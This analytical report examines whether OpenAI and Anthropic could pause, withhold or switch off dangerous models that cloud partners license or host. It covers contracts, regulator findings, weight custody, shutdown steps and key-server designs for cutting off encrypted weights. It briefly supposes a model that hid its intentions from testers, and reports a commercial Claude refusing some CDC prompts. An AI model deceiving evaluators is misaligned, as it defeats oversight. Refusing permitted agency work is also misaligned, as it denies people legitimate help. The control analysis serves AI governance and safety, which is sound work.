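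This is an on-the-record statement from one of the two parties, so it is better evidence than an anonymous leak. However, it comes from a single article, in which Microsoft commented that the new agreement was more predictable but did not mention research. The statement is at least consistent with Microsoft's annual report, where the company writes that it holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". That description does not mention research methods, but "including" means that the list may be incomplete.

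The statement implies that OpenAI had been transferring research IP to Microsoft before April. It concerns future transfers and does not require Microsoft to return anything, and Microsoft's engineers still know any training methods they learned from OpenAI in 2025. Microsoft is evidently building on what it has received as well as reselling it. On its earnings call for the quarter that ended in March 2026, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate products and lower its costs, and gave examples from its Copilot assistant.

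A wind-down also takes time, and OpenAI gave the Financial Times no completion date. A model that OpenAI paused in May 2026 might have been among the material it was still handing over.

The exception for what Microsoft needs in order to commercialise models is the weakest part of the arrangement from a safety point of view. Its natural purpose is to let Microsoft run the models it sells. A new model may need special inference software, for example, without which Microsoft could not offer it on Azure. But Microsoft could argue that if it has a licence to a model OpenAI has withheld, the weights are "necessary" to commercialise that model. The exception would then cover the material that the wind-down seems meant to protect. OpenAI would reply that the exception covers know-how for products already on the market and gives Microsoft no power to decide what becomes a product.

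OpenAI's reply is more plausible, because the wind-down would change little under Microsoft's version. The wind-down therefore probably reduces how much of OpenAI's unreleased work Microsoft receives. The size of the reduction depends on who decides what is necessary, and neither company has said who does.

### If OpenAI withdraws a model

The licence favours Microsoft most clearly when a model is already on sale. Microsoft could argue that a released GPT model is plainly one of OpenAI's "models and products", that the licence lasts through 2032, and that the companies announced no exception for a model OpenAI later considers dangerous. It could add that it gave up exclusivity in return for certainty, and that it would have very little certainty if OpenAI could cancel the licence one model at a time.

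OpenAI's best argument is that the licence covers a model only until OpenAI retires it. Developers regularly replace old models, so a licence lasting several years presumably has some rule for retired ones. OpenAI could also cite the October guardrails condition, if it survived, or any usage rules in the full contract. These arguments depend largely on terms that nobody outside the companies has described. On the announced terms alone, Microsoft has the better case for continuing to use a withdrawn model.

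The new payment terms also affect whether Microsoft would want to use a model that OpenAI withholds. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's account of The Information's reporting. It now keeps all of that revenue. It also receives 20% of what OpenAI earns from OpenAI's own products, including sales through rival clouds, according to the Financial Times' source. Infobae notes that neither company has publicly confirmed the percentage.

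If OpenAI withdrew a popular model from its own service and persuaded Amazon to stop selling it too, Microsoft would lose its 20% of those sales. But if Microsoft kept the model running on Azure, it would be the only company selling the model and would owe OpenAI nothing on its Azure sales.

The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft makes this worse. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. The Financial Times' source thought the cap was probably annual, which fits poorly with the companies' phrase "a total cap". If PitchBook is right, Microsoft could have a licence to OpenAI's models for several years while receiving no share of OpenAI's sales, so it would lose less money by competing with OpenAI to sell a model OpenAI had withdrawn.

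However, Microsoft would have a strong commercial reason not to sell a model that OpenAI had publicly called dangerous, because it could lose OpenAI as a very large customer. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae. That figure combines cloud services with the revenue share, and Microsoft did not give the split. This reason for restraint would become weaker if OpenAI bought more of its computing elsewhere.

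### If OpenAI withholds a finished model

OpenAI is in a stronger position here because Microsoft might not have the model's files. Microsoft would have to show both that its licence covers the model and that OpenAI must deliver it.

**Is an unreleased model a licensed "model"?** Microsoft's strongest argument is that the companies licensed "models and products". If a model had to be on sale to count, "products" alone would nearly have been enough. A finished set of weights is a model in the ordinary sense whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Microsoft could add that the October definition of research IP covered models *intended* only for internal use, whereas OpenAI trained this one for release and only later decided to withhold it.

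OpenAI could answer that the October terms covered unreleased models separately, as research IP. If "models" already meant every model OpenAI trained, the companies would not have needed to include internal ones under research IP. The April announcement renews the licence for models and products without mentioning research, and OpenAI says it is winding down research transfers. On this reading, a withheld model stays outside the licence until OpenAI releases it.

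OpenAI's argument seems clearly better if it built the model only for its own researchers, but Microsoft has a respectable case if OpenAI prepared the model for launch and then withheld it. A safety pause is more likely to take the second form, since developers often find the worst problems in the tests they run shortly before release.

**Must OpenAI deliver it?** The companies announced what Microsoft may use, but not what OpenAI must hand over, when, or in what form. Microsoft could argue that a licence to future models is worthless if the owner can keep the files, so the contract must contain a duty to deliver them. The wind-down exception gives this argument some support, because OpenAI apparently expects to keep transferring whatever Microsoft needs for its business.

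That supports a duty to deliver models that OpenAI is releasing, but it is much weaker support for a duty to deliver a model that OpenAI has decided nobody should sell. OpenAI could argue that Microsoft gets its money's worth from the many models it does release, and that no sensible developer would promise to hand over every future model regardless of how dangerous it turned out to be. If Microsoft sued for delivery, OpenAI would still hold the weights during the dispute.

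The phrase "ship first on Azure" almost certainly does not oblige OpenAI to ship at all. It sets an order, so OpenAI would break the rule by launching a product on Amazon before Azure, but not by launching it nowhere. The announcement contains no release schedule and no minimum number of products. Microsoft's best argument would be that OpenAI cannot take its money and capacity for years while withholding everything useful, but that complaint is about the whole partnership and would not give Microsoft a right to one particular model.

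A partial pause is contractually more complicated than withholding a model from everyone, even when the exceptions are careful and good for safety. OpenAI might decide that a model is too dangerous for the public but give access to a few hospitals, banks or government agencies that want to find weaknesses in their own software. Microsoft could then say that OpenAI had shipped a product and should have shipped it on Azure first. OpenAI could call the arrangement a test. The companies have not publicly defined "ship" or "product", so either could be right.

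The Azure-first rule might also give Microsoft a copy of the model before OpenAI decides to withhold it, if Microsoft needs the files early to prepare for launch day. OpenAI could then no longer rely on not having delivered the model. The case would depend on whether the licence covers an unreleased model, which is Microsoft's strongest argument. OpenAI could avoid this by delivering the weights only after its final safety decision, though this would slow the launch.

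### If OpenAI halts a training run

Microsoft's claim to a half-trained model is weaker still. Its best argument starts from the rights it held to OpenAI's confidential methods under the October 2025 terms. The April announcement did not expressly cancel those rights, and OpenAI's statement was about transfers. Microsoft could therefore argue that it is still allowed to use the methods behind a halted run, even if OpenAI no longer sends them. It could also point out that a checkpoint consists of weights, which the October terms treated as non-research IP.

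OpenAI would answer that a partly trained model is neither a product nor a "model" in the sense the companies meant, and that Microsoft does not need a transfer at that stage because it has nothing to commercialise. This argument is strong, because a contractual right to every partial version saved during another company's training run would be strange, and no public term suggests that Microsoft has one.

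OpenAI would find it harder to withhold its training methods. Suppose it halted a run in late 2026 because a new training method had produced a model that hid its intentions from testers. Microsoft would probably never receive the method if OpenAI had developed it after the wind-down took effect. But if OpenAI had developed and shared it in 2025, Microsoft could already have what it needed to try something similar on its own chips, despite the pause. Whether it could lawfully do so would depend on research rights that the April announcement does not mention.

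### Terms the companies have not announced

The most important missing terms are fairly ordinary parts of a licence:

- what counts as a "model", and whether an unreleased or partly trained one qualifies
- which files OpenAI must deliver, and how long before a launch
- whether OpenAI can suspend Microsoft's use of a model on safety grounds, and with how much notice
- whether the guardrails condition from October 2025 survived, and which models it covers
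- what Microsoft may do with research IP that it already has
- who decides what Microsoft needs to commercialise a model
- whether Microsoft must delete its copies when OpenAI withdraws a model or when the licence ends.

Microsoft describes its rights in one sentence in the overview of its annual report. In the risk factors, the section where a company warns investors about what could go wrong, Microsoft adds that changes in contracts or in access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive, and that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it has arrangements with. These warnings are standard and are not evidence that OpenAI can withhold a model.

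OpenAI similarly described its ties to Microsoft as a risk in an investor document, according to *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*, a Reuters story in The Standard. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure unrelated to any prospectus. The document dates from March 2026, before the amendment, so it cannot explain the April terms.

A prospectus for OpenAI's own stock-market listing would probably be more useful, because American rules generally require a company going public to disclose its most important contracts. In its note from the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook treats that filing as still to come. Even a filed contract might have gaps, since companies can black out terms they consider commercially sensitive, and the delivery terms for future models could easily be among them.

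## Anthropic's distribution contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic and its partners have announced rights to Claude that are narrower than Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may sell access to Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft may also use it in their own products. Anthropic has also promised Amazon future generations of Claude, and Amazon's customers get a period of exclusive fine-tuning on new models. The contracts behind these announcements could give any of the three companies more rights.

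### What Anthropic's filing makes public

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits to the S-1 registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. Five are financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Another fourteen cover matters such as office leases, severance, a credit agreement and a chip lease. None of the contracts Rijo lists is an agreement to sell Claude.

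The unfiled sales contracts may still be important or contain special rights. American rules let a company leave out contracts it signs in the ordinary course of business, unless the business substantially depends on them, as it might on a contract to sell most of its products. The three cloud companies together bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, but each contract alone may not meet that standard. Some terms on selling Claude could also be in the AWS and Google agreements that Anthropic did file. Anthropic can add exhibits later, and it had already amended the S-1 by 2 November.

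The filed agreements are also incomplete. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and various prices. The rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and does not consider material to investors. If Anthropic files a distribution contract, it would struggle to argue that a partner's right to keep a withdrawn model is immaterial. It might more easily black out the number of days' notice it must give, which could matter almost as much in an emergency.

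According to the filing, as Hindustan Times reports, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on an earlier confidential draft of the filing, puts 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion and the fees at roughly $351 million, or 16% of those sales.

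The fees seem to have risen steeply since. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, so its sales through the three clouds came to nearly $8 billion. Its fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than in the same period a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of what their customers paid for Claude. Anthropic has other sales partners, so the true share may be lower.

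This arrangement gives a partner less reason to keep selling a withdrawn model than Microsoft would have if OpenAI withdrew one. Microsoft keeps all its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Amazon would presumably still owe Anthropic most of the price of each sale, and if it paid, Anthropic would see from the payments that sales were continuing. Amazon could keep the whole price only by breaking the payment terms as well.

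### What Anthropic promised Amazon

The most specific public promise dates from September 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The two companies jointly announced a "long-term commitment" to give AWS customers access through Bedrock to "future generations of its foundation models", meaning Anthropic's large general-purpose models, such as Claude.

Amazon could cite that promise if Anthropic withheld a finished next-generation model, because Anthropic arguably promised that Amazon's customers would get it. But a generation of Claude usually includes several models, so Anthropic could withhold the most dangerous one and still supply the others. The promise is also a long-term commitment without a schedule, so a few months' delay would be hard to call a breach.

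Withholding a new model from everyone would not breach Anthropic's 2023 promise to Amazon, but releasing it on Anthropic's own service and refusing it to Amazon might. If AWS kept running a dangerous Claude model after Anthropic withdrew it, Anthropic's most effective threat would probably be to refuse to deliver the next one, because Amazon wants new models to sell. But if the 2023 promise is still binding and has no exception for a partner's misconduct, Anthropic could be in breach if it carried out that threat while selling the new model itself.

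Under the terms announced in 2023, Amazon's own developers could also build with Claude through Bedrock and use it across Amazon's businesses. Amazon is therefore a user of Claude as well as a reseller, and a withdrawal could break its own products, which would give it a practical reason to ask for more time. But under the announced terms, Amazon's developers reach Claude through Bedrock, just as its customers do, and a right to use a service is much narrower than a right to take the weights and build a new model from them.

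In November 2024 Amazon and Anthropic added a form of exclusivity. Amazon announced that AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning with their own data, which only they would have "for a period of time on new Claude models". This goes beyond a plain distribution right because it lets AWS customers alter a model's behaviour before customers of other clouds can, but it covers only customising Claude within AWS's service.

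Customised versions could make it harder to withdraw a model. Anthropic might discover a fault in the original model after hundreds of companies had made their own variants, and the fault could be milder in some variants and worse in others. The exclusive period helps a little, because all the early variants would be on Bedrock and Anthropic would have only one partner to contact.

Both promises predate a further deal that Anthropic and Amazon struck in April 2026, in which Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times. The newer deal may have extended, narrowed or replaced the earlier promises.

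### What Google and Microsoft may do

Microsoft's rights to Claude come from a deal in November 2025. According to *Novi moćan AI savez*, a Croatian news report by tportal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which in return would offer Claude to Foundry customers and Copilot users. Microsoft also said it could invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Microsoft uses Claude in its own product, Copilot, as well as listing it in a catalogue. When Nadella announced the deal, he presented Claude as giving customers more choice alongside OpenAI. A Copilot user may not know or care which developer's model wrote an answer, so if Anthropic withdrew a Claude model, Microsoft could often send the same work to a GPT model and keep the customer. Microsoft therefore has less to lose from a pause than a partner whose product depends on a single developer.

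Google sells Claude through Vertex AI and, like Amazon, keeps a fee. Rijo describes financial terms under which Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets. These terms give Anthropic a reason to keep a profitable model on sale, though they don't give Google a right to use Claude. If Anthropic withdrew the model for long, it could lose investment as well as customers.

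Anthropic could probably survive that loss. It had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi. The funding condition might still influence a close decision, such as whether to withdraw a model immediately or leave it on sale for another two weeks while engineers look for a fix.

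| Partner and developer | Announced right to the models | What it has beyond resale |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence to intellectual property for models and products through 2032 | Launches on Azure first; use in Microsoft's products; knowledge from earlier research transfers |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Access for AWS customers to future generations of Claude | Exclusive fine-tuning for a time; use by Amazon's own developers |
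| Google and Anthropic | Sale of Claude through its cloud platform | Funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue, which is not a right to Claude |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Sale of Claude in Foundry | Use of Claude in Copilot |

The main difference is that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which exists whether or not OpenAI is selling anything, while Amazon's announced rights are to a supply of Claude models for its customers. If Anthropic stops supplying a model, Amazon may have a claim for breach of contract, but that is a weaker basis for running the model than a licence to the technology.

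### What competition regulators found

Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny. That scrutiny is useful here because regulators can demand contracts that companies keep from the public. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published a report a year later.

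FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained more than the right to sell models. Depending on the partnership, they also had equity, a share of revenue, consultation rights, some control or exclusivity, and access to the developer's intellectual property and confidential business information. Amazon and Google may therefore be more than ordinary resellers, even though their press releases mostly mention resale.

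The FTC has to protect confidential business information, and its staff described many terms without naming the partnership, so readers can't assume that every term on its list applies to every company. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology could explain much of the finding on intellectual property. The report does not establish that Amazon or Google may copy Claude or continue to run it after a withdrawal. It also predates Microsoft's deal with Anthropic by ten months.

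In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether Anthropic's partnerships counted as mergers it could investigate. In September it decided that Amazon's did not, because Anthropic's British business and the companies' combined market share were too small. That decision did not settle how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic.

The CMA's November decision on Google is more relevant to a pause. The CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence, meaning the ability to affect Anthropic's commercial policy. That makes it less likely that Google could have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing a model in 2024, but Google's financial ties to Anthropic have since grown much larger. Influence over a developer's decisions is also separate from permission to use its models, so a partner with no influence could still have a contract that lets it sell a model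 for another six months.

### Whether a partner could pressure Anthropic

The partners have little formal power to prevent a pause. Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no right to a board observer, and the financing terms cap its stake at 12%, according to Mint. By contrast, Microsoft had an effective veto over OpenAI's major corporate decisions in 2019. Anthropic plans to give a company owned by its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board.

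Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A director who voted for an expensive pause could rely on that duty if shareholders complained. The duty would not be a defence against Amazon in a dispute over a sales contract, because a company's duties to its shareholders do not normally excuse it from its promises to others.

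The computing contracts also protect Amazon. Mint reports that Anthropic cannot cancel its $110 billion commitment to AWS unless Amazon commits a material breach. If Anthropic withdrew a model and AWS kept selling it, AWS might breach the distribution contract but not the computing contract. Anthropic would then still have to pay Amazon for ten years, so it could not credibly threaten to take all its business elsewhere.

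Anthropic has made similar, growing commitments to the other two partners. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended S-1 raises the minimum for Google to $121.3 billion and puts the total for the three companies at $276.2 billion. Anthropic pays as the capacity arrives, so a partner would not be paid for capacity it failed to deliver.

These commitments also reduce a partner's reasons to fight a pause. Amazon will receive its $110 billion even if Anthropic halts a training run and leaves the chips idle. If Anthropic withdraws a model, Amazon loses its fee on sales of that model, but some customers will move to another model on Bedrock and keep paying. A pause would harm Amazon more if it reduced the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

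Anthropic may still worry about upsetting its suppliers. Reuters quotes its warning that conflicts of interest with partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", meaning chips and data centres. Google has particular leverage because Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's specialised AI chips, from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic therefore has good reason to give Google plenty of warning before withdrawing a popular model, even if no contract requires it.

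Anthropic also seems to have limited interest in a long pause. thezvi reads the S-1 as a refusal to slow frontier development alone. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the industry to slow down with it. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over more of the work of improving AI. This position concerns the pace of its whole research programme, so Anthropic could still withdraw one dangerous model or delay one training run, as it did in 2026.

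### What a cloud company owes its customers

Amazon or Google bills customers who buy Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI. The cloud company may therefore have made promises to those customers about how long a model will remain available. Such promises cannot give the cloud company more rights to Claude, because a company cannot pass on permission it does not have.

A cloud company's contracts with its customers can still slow a withdrawal. If AWS had promised its customers sixty days' notice and Anthropic ended its permission overnight, AWS would have to break either its contract with Anthropic or its contracts with thousands of customers. A cloud company would want to draft its contracts to avoid that choice. It could tell customers that a model may be withdrawn immediately for safety reasons, or it could require Anthropic to give the same sixty days' notice. The second solution would delay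 a pause, because it would give the cloud company a right to keep offering the model during the notice period.

Anthropic might also be able to end customers' permission to use Claude while a partner was still running it, if those customers had to accept Anthropic's usage rules before using the model through a cloud company. Banks and hospitals would probably comply, because their lawyers would insist on it. But ending permission would do little to stop criminals who were using the model to attack other companies, and that kind of misuse is likely to cause a withdrawal.

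### If Anthropic withdraws, withholds or halts a model

Microsoft is the easiest partner to deal with when Anthropic withdraws a model, because Anthropic runs the Foundry service itself and can turn the model off. Microsoft might claim compensation if its contract guaranteed a longer period of service, but the model would already be off by then.

Amazon matters more because AWS runs Claude on Bedrock itself. On the announced terms, Amazon would have a weaker case for continuing to offer a paused Claude model than Microsoft would for a withdrawn GPT model, because the 2023 promise covers future generations and does not guarantee that any one model will stay on sale. To continue lawfully, Amazon would need a more specific term, such as a notice period, which supply contracts often include to give resellers time to move their customers. If the companies wrote a notice period for ordinary retirements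 and made no exception for emergencies, Amazon could have permission to sell a dangerous model for months. Google could be in the same position if its contract has a similar term.

Anthropic's position is stronger when it withholds a model from everyone. Amazon could complain, but a promise to supply customers does not obviously entitle it to launch the model without Anthropic's agreement. As with Microsoft, the difficult period is just before a planned release. AWS might already have a working copy, particularly if it was preparing to offer fine-tuning on launch day, but it would have no announced right to use it. Anthropic would want a term requiring Amazon to delete the copy, because Amazon's staff might still test a model that Amazon had no right to sell.

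A limited release would be harder to defend, as it would be for OpenAI. If Anthropic supplied a few security companies through its own service, Amazon could argue that some of them were AWS customers and that the 2023 promise applied. Anthropic could answer that promising to make models widely available does not remove its right to choose who gets a dangerous one. It could also avoid the dispute by letting approved customers use the model through Bedrock, but then AWS would receive a copy of the model Anthropic was trying to restrict.

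Amazon's announced rights are least useful to it when Anthropic halts a training run, because they concern models for customers, and Anthropic does not supply customers with half-trained checkpoints. To claim a checkpoint or a training method, Amazon would have to rely on some other part of its contracts. Amazon does see more of the training than an ordinary reseller would, because Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and the two companies develop the chips together. Amazon's engineers have probably learned a good deal about training large models efficiently on that hardware. After a halt, Amazon could still use that knowledge on other models unless its agreement with Anthropic forbids it.

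## Technical records of who holds the weights and who can switch a model off

Product documentation is the best public evidence of whether a partner has a copy of a model and can run it without the developer. The companies write it mainly for customers who want to know where their data goes, so it has more detail on who can read a prompt than on who can turn a model off, though the same party can usually do both.

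### Claude and GPT models on Bedrock

AWS has a separate deployment account for each developer in every region, so withdrawing a model from Bedrock would mean removing it region by region, which only AWS's staff could do. AWS's description of these accounts mentions copies of the developer's software but not weights. The copies probably include the weights, though, because they are made after the developer has delivered the model, and Bedrock could not answer requests without the weights.

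Developers may once have had slightly more control. An answer on AWS's help forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes older documentation in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account" and Bedrock had permission to call them there. A developer that could upload files might also have been able to delete them, although the quoted passage doesn't mention deletion.

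AWS also handles monitoring for misuse. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share the prompts and answers it retains with outside developers. Some developers will offer their models only if Amazon does human review, and AWS's *Data retention* specifies that AWS does this review inside its own systems. A developer can therefore negotiate safety conditions for Bedrock but relies on AWS to carry them out, and it might learn of misuse there only if AWS reported it.

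A developer is also unlikely to be able to switch off its model on Bedrock by turning off a classifier. A classifier on the developer's own servers would need to read customers' prompts, which isn't possible according to AWS's documentation.

AWS describes deployment accounts in the same terms for all developers, so OpenAI is probably in the same position as Anthropic. OpenAI may have negotiated a different arrangement, since it joined Bedrock much later and had more bargaining power than most developers.

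### Services that Anthropic runs in a partner's cloud

Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS. When the service launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) told customers that their data was processed outside AWS's security boundary. Workspaces created since 18 September 2026 now run on AWS infrastructure, while older ones may still run elsewhere. Anthropic remained the operator throughout, so a model's location is a poor guide to who controls it.

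Anthropic also tells customers that they can use Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock together and "fail over between them", so their software switches to one service when the other stops working. This is sensible protection against an outage, but it could undermine a pause. If Anthropic turned off a dangerous model on its own service on Monday and AWS turned it off on Bedrock on Wednesday, some customers' software would send the same requests for two days to Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot see them.

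Anthropic also runs Claude in Foundry, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the provider of the service-level agreement, the promise to customers about how reliable the service will be. Anthropic would therefore have to answer for a sudden withdrawal. Claude models in Foundry follow the same retirement schedule as on Anthropic's own API.

Foundry's two hosting options differ in where the weights are. According to Anthropic's list of models as of November 2026, only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure machines. Every Fable and Mythos model in Foundry runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic can therefore sell Mythos, the line it treats most cautiously and offers only to selected customers, through Foundry without putting the weights in Microsoft's data centres.

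### Vertex AI and Azure

It is unclear who runs Claude on Google's Vertex AI. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, lists Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as examples of services in which the cloud company provides the interface to a model. Google's arrangement may therefore resemble Amazon's, but the list does not settle who operates a particular model, because it also includes Microsoft's Azure AI services, and Anthropic itself runs the Claude models that Microsoft later added.

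In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka infers that Claude's weights are in a large number of Google's data centres because Google offers Claude in many regions. This is a reasonable inference, although Google could send requests from several regions to the same machines.

Microsoft probably runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself. Under the October 2025 terms, it retained intellectual property that included weights and inference code, which are what a company would need to run the models on its own. It is unknown whether OpenAI kept any technical means of stopping the models.

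| Service | Who runs the model | Where the weights are | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's deployment accounts | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, probably | AWS's deployment accounts, probably | AWS; OpenAI's ability unknown |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Systems Anthropic manages, some of them in AWS | Anthropic; AWS could block logins |
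| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure machines | Anthropic; Microsoft could block logins |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic; Microsoft could block logins |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Unknown | Google's data centres, probably | Google, probably; Anthropic's ability unknown |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, probably | Azure, probably | Microsoft, probably; OpenAI's ability unknown |

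### How a shutdown would proceed

Suppose Anthropic withdraws a Claude model everywhere. For Foundry, its engineers set their own servers to reject requests for that model. A customer's request still passes Microsoft's login check, but Anthropic's servers return an error. Anthropic can then shut down the machines running the model and delete the weights, including any on Azure machines. Microsoft would presumably remove the model from its catalogue later, but Anthropic can switch the model off without any action by Microsoft. Claude Platform on AWS would work in much the same way.

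On Bedrock, Anthropic has to ask, and the documented architecture implies a longer sequence:

1. Anthropic tells AWS that it is withdrawing the model.
2. AWS decides whether to comply and how quickly, which may depend on notice periods in its contracts.
3. AWS blocks requests for the model in every region.
4. AWS also blocks the variants that customers have made by fine-tuning.
5. AWS deletes the model from its deployment accounts, along with any backups.
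6. Anthropic tries to confirm that AWS has done all this.

Anthropic acts directly only at the beginning and the end. It could open an ordinary AWS account, send the model a request and see whether it gets an error, which would be a decent test of whether AWS had stopped selling the model. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether a team at Amazon was running the model internally or whether AWS had kept a copy, because it can't inspect the accounts or their logs.

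AWS can probably block requests quickly once it decides to act. Deleting the model takes longer and is harder to check, and AWS could put the model back into service until the deletion is finished.

### What the Pentagon lawsuit established

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced better evidence on this question than any product page. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the government argued in part that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation.

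Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" and lacked the access needed to disable the technology, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

The judge accepted Anthropic's account in August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went largely in Anthropic's favour. The order describes the following facts as undisputed or as evidence the government did not rebut:

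- Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and from then on it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard scores their risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.
- Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.
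- The limits on how the Pentagon may use Claude are purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting itself as powerless, but the Pentagon had an equally strong interest in proving the opposite and had access to the systems. It offered no evidence that Anthropic could get into them, and by August it had backed away from the claim. This is therefore much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own product.

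The Pentagon's deployment resembles Bedrock in the ways that matter most for a pause. Another organisation runs a copy of the model that Anthropic has delivered, and Anthropic can't see how that organisation uses it. Cloud companies were also involved in both arrangements, since the Pentagon used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. But the court order's findings concern Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on military systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the order doesn't specify who operates them on Bedrock. For commercial customers, the main evidence that Anthropic can't access the models on Bedrock is therefore AWS's own documentation, which the court's findings make more believable.

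In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The court noted that Anthropic fixed this by working with outside partners as well as the government. Anthropic evidently did not, or could not, fix it by changing a setting itself, though one incident is only limited evidence about commercial models.

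The administration's order to stop using Claude also gives some idea of how long a shutdown takes when the operator wants it. The president issued the order on 27 February, and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked access to Claude immediately. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal. His help would have been of limited use if the staff running those systems had wanted to keep the model.

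The lawsuit also shows why a developer might hesitate to build an off switch. The Pentagon treated even the possibility of one as a threat to national security, and a bank that runs its business on Claude might have similar concerns. Anthropic defended itself by proving that it could not turn off a deployed model. Adding that ability to its partners' systems now would be awkward, even though it would help in a pause.

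### Keeping the weights encrypted

A developer could let a partner run a model but not read its weights. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic described how in their June 2025 paper on confidential inference. A computer needs the unencrypted weights to produce an answer, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. Confidential inference therefore decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read.

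Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the partner the encrypted files. A separate key server holds the key.
2. The partner starts an agreed program inside an enclave. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered the code, and signs a document containing it.
3. The enclave sends the key server this document, along with a temporary public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the enclave can read.
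4. The key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering requests.

To pause the model, the developer would make the key server refuse at step 4. The partner would still have the files but couldn't use them to start the model on another machine. Machines already running the model would have the decrypted weights in memory and could continue until someone restarted them. Stopping those as well would require the agreed program to request fresh permission at regular intervals, perhaps every hour, and erase the weights if it didn't get it. The paper is about preventing theft, so this check would be an addition to its design. For particularly risky models, the paper does suggest that the developer could keep the key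 server offline except when someone needs to load the weights. That would suit a pause, since the partner would get no key unless the developer acted.

Whether any of this could stop a determined partner depends on where the key server is. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. That might be enough in an ordinary dispute, because the partner's engineers would have to break into a customer's account to get the key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company essentially has access to such a service and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights. The pause would then work only if the partner chose to respect it, as on Bedrock.

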